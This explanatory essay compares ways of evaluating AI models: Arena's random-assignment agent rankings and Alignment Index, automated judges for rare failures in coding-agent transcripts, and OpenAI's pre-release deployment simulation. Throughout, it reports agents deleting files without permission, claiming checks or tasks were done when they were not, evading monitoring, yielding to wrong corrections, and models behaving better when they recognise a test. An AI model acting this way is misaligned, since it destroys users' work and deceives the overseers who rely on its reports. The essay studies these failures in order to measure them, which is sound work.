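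Random assignment does not prevent this, because it makes the tasks equally difficult, on average, only across all of each model's sessions. A strong model may fail only on the hardest tasks, while a weak one also fails on easy tasks, where failures are simple to repair, so comparing only the failures compares the models on different tasks.

Steerability has another weakness, because users' corrections can be wrong. Arena found that when agents push back, they usually sound firm but rarely hold their position under further pressure. An agent that gives in to a mistaken correction may please the user and earn credit for it, much as a sycophantic chatbot earns good ratings.

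On 18 November, Arena revised its method again and introduced an overall Agent Arena Index. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covers 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions. It lists task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability, but not tool hallucination.

Claude Fable 5.2 led this index with 1,487, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,380. On task completion alone, the two were only four points apart (1,338 and 1,334), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was ahead of both. Most of Fable's overall lead seems to come from the other signals. Its median task cost $33.11 and took an hour, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes for Opus 5.5. All three models were at their maximum setting. A user who mainly wants the job finished might prefer either of the cheaper models.

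### What random assignment settles

When people choose their own model, those with the hardest problems may pick the strongest one, which then appears to fail more often. Enthusiasts may also choose a favourite and rate it generously. Random assignment removes both problems, so with enough sessions, differences in average outcomes come from the models rather than from who chose them.

Users' approval and disapproval clicks are an incomplete signal because many users leave without clicking, and the model can affect who clicks. Suppose two models each succeed on 700 of 1,000 tasks. For the first, users click after 10% of successes and 10% of failures, which gives 70 approvals and 30 disapprovals, or a 70% approval rate. The second writes friendlier closing messages, and users click after 20% of its successes and 10% of its failures. It gets 140 approvals and 30 disapprovals, or an 82% approval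 rate, even though both models succeed equally often. Publishing the share of tasks with a click for each model would help readers spot this.

Missing clicks also reduce precision. The August ranking had about 1.79 million sessions, an average of about 36,600 per model. If only 5% of those sessions contained a click, each model would have about 1,800 outcomes, and its approval rate would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. New models have fewer sessions, so their margins would be wider.

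Random assignment also doesn't show how a model would perform in a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, which can affect the result. In September 2026 Arena tested 21 combinations of models and coding harnesses and found that the harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. A company with its own harness therefore can't assume that its costs will match Arena's. Its employees may also give agents different work from Arena's visitors, who chose to use a public site and may avoid uploading confidential files.

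### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena published an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It covers failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena's examples include deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that the agent never performed. IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* describes false attribution as crediting statements or facts to the wrong source, and deceptive completion as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

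Arena says newer generations of models generally do better, and names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. IT之家 reports that in the preliminary ranking several OpenAI models were near the top, Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. These positions probably depend on small differences. The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. If one model fails in a certain way in 2.0% of its sessions and another in 1.5%, the difference of 0.5 points is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the order could be due to chance.

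The index also measures something the user's approval does not. Suppose a photographer asks an agent to redesign a website and keep all the existing pictures.

| | The photographer likes the site | The photographer dislikes the site |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed the request | The design is good and every picture is still there | Every picture is still there, but the design is ugly |
| The agent breached the request | The design is good, but the agent deleted old pictures | The design is ugly and the agent deleted old pictures |

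An evaluator who relied on complaints would find the two cases on the right, although an ugly design is not a breach. The evaluator would miss the lower-left case if the photographer didn't notice the deletion, and the photographer might even click "approve". An evaluator therefore has to judge a breach by what the user authorised before the agent acted rather than by how the user reacted afterwards.

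That judgement is sometimes difficult. A request to "clean up this project" probably permits deleting temporary files, but it may or may not cover an old draft. Agents that use common sense will score badly if the evaluator counts every unrequested deletion as a breach, but they can do a lot of damage without penalty if only deletions the user had forbidden count. A sensible rule is to be stricter when an action is hard to reverse, because asking first takes the user a few seconds and a lost file may be impossible to replace.

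Some false claims are also easier to establish than others. If an agent reports that all tests passed but the session log contains no test command, the claim is false whatever the user thought of it. Deciding whether a market report is complete takes more judgement. In its June analysis, Arena called it "bluffing" when an agent could have disclosed that its work was incomplete but presented it as finished. That definition excludes honest mistakes about progress, but applying it requires evidence of what the agent could have known.

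### Labelling rare failures

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions, and from the researchers' own internal use of coding agents. The researchers built detailed automated judges to detect overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done or concealing errors, and evasion of monitoring, which means weakening a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. Severe cases were rare in the SWE-chat sessions, with overselling in 1.8% and evasion of monitoring in 1.9%.

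When failures are this rare, a judge can be accurate overall and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 180 of 10,000 sessions contain severe overselling, and a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 162 sessions correctly and 196 wrongly, so more than half of its flags are wrong even though its overall accuracy is almost 98%. The measured rate of severe overselling would be 3.6% instead of the true 1.8%.

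People therefore need to check a sample of the flagged sessions and a separate, large sample of the unflagged ones. In this example the judge misses 18 cases among 9,642 unflagged sessions, about one in 540, so someone who read 100 of them would usually find none. Reviewers also need the full log of the agent's actions, because the final message may contain the false claim.

Validation also has to cover each model separately, because a judge may miss false claims more often in one model's fluent reports than in another's blunt ones. Two human reviewers should independently label some of the same sessions to show how much people agree on the limits of the agent's permission.

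Random assignment gives a better basis for ranking models than studies of existing transcripts do. In the SWE-chat data, developers chose their own agents, so a model with many failures may have been given longer or riskier tasks. Such data can show that severe failures happen in real work, but they are weak evidence about which model is safer.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Arena can observe a model only once people are using it. Deployment simulation, a method from OpenAI, estimates how a model will behave before its release:

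1. OpenAI takes recent conversations from one of its existing products.
2. It removes the older model's response and keeps the conversation up to that point.
3. The candidate model writes a new response.
4. OpenAI searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of failure and estimates how often unwanted behaviour occurs.
5. After release, it measures the same behaviour in real use and compares the result with the forecast.

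Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most ordinary safety tests cover too few situations, are unrepresentative of real use, and are recognisable as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. As an alternative, the researchers built their simulation from real conversations with identifying details removed, so that it looks like ordinary use.

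Real traffic also helps evaluators find rare failures. If a model does something unwanted in one of every 10,000 responses, a test with 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). An evaluator who regenerates 100,000 responses can expect 10 cases on average. If they find exactly 10, the 95% range for the true rate is about 5 to 18 per 100,000, which is wide but still enough to distinguish a rare fault from a common one.

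A rate alone doesn't show how much harm to expect. Ten rude replies and ten replies that help someone hurt themselves would give the same figure, so an evaluator has to grade severity as well as measure frequency. The grading criteria need to be fixed before release, or a developer could classify an awkward result as minor after seeing it.

### Checking forecasts against later use

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models and uncovered previously hidden misbehaviour. The 92% is a strong result if a trend means whether an error becomes more or less common, since guessing would be right about half the time.

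It is easier to predict whether a fault will become more or less common than to predict its rate. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 responses, the simulation forecasts a rise to 2, and the released model produces 20. The forecast correctly predicted a rise, but it was ten times too low, an error that could change the decision to release. A developer should therefore also report the ratio of the observed rate to the forecast rate for each fault, including faults that seemed too rare to matter.

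Forecasts can go wrong because the recorded user was talking to a different model. If the old model gave brief answers, the user may have asked for more detail, and the candidate model then has to respond to a request that its own answers would not have prompted. This matters more later in the conversation. Users may also bring new tasks once they hear that a model is better at them, and earlier conversations don't include those tasks.

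Nobody reads the regenerated response and replies, so the method also can't show whether a user would object, follow bad advice or come back for more. It couldn't have shown how weeks of flattery from the April 2025 GPT-4o update affected anyone, though it could have shown that the update flattered people more than its predecessor did, if OpenAI's graders had looked for flattery or noticed it. Simulating agents adds another difficulty, because a candidate model may run a command that the old model never tried, and the simulation then has to supply a realistic result.

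Outside researchers also have limited access to users' conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share these private conversations, so the best evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it. OpenAI has examined whether outsiders could run the same test with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations. A public dataset allows independent checks, but it becomes outdated, its conversations may not resemble those on a particular company's product, and a model may have been trained on them.

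### Trials, live sessions and simulations compared

| | Oxford trial | Agent Arena | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real people, invented medical problems | Real people, their own tasks | Real messages, but no reaction from the user |
| Control | Known scenarios, random assignment and a control group | Random assignment, but every task is different | The same conversations for every model |
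| Privacy | Participants need not reveal their own health problems | Evaluators examine users' work and messages | Uses private conversations after removing identifying details |
| Main cost | Recruiting people again for each new set of models | Running a service that attracts enough users | Generating and grading many responses, and access to past conversations |
| Harm the user doesn't notice | Detectable when the researchers know the right answer | Detectable from logs and checks, but not from user feedback | Detectable in a response if graders know what to look for |

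The trial has the least natural tasks but the best evidence about benefit, because it compared people who used a model with people who didn't. Its participants were not ill and had nothing at stake, so they may have taken less care than a worried patient would. Agent Arena has no group working without an agent, so it can show that one agent does better than another, but not whether the user would have finished sooner without either.

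The simulation gives the most precise comparison between models because both answer the same messages. Suppose a candidate and its predecessor each respond to the same 50,000 conversations. In 60 of them only the candidate invents a source, and in 30 only the predecessor does. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two models were equally prone to inventing sources. In live sessions, differences between tasks would add noise and could hide a change of this size.

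All three designs have difficulty detecting harm that appears later or outside the record. Trial participants go home after the scenario. A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but not that the user needed it six months later, and a regenerated response affects nobody. Finding such harm requires following up with people. An evaluator could ask permission to inspect a random sample of finished agent projects after a month, including those that users had approved. They could then check whether the code still worked, the sources existed and any files were missing.
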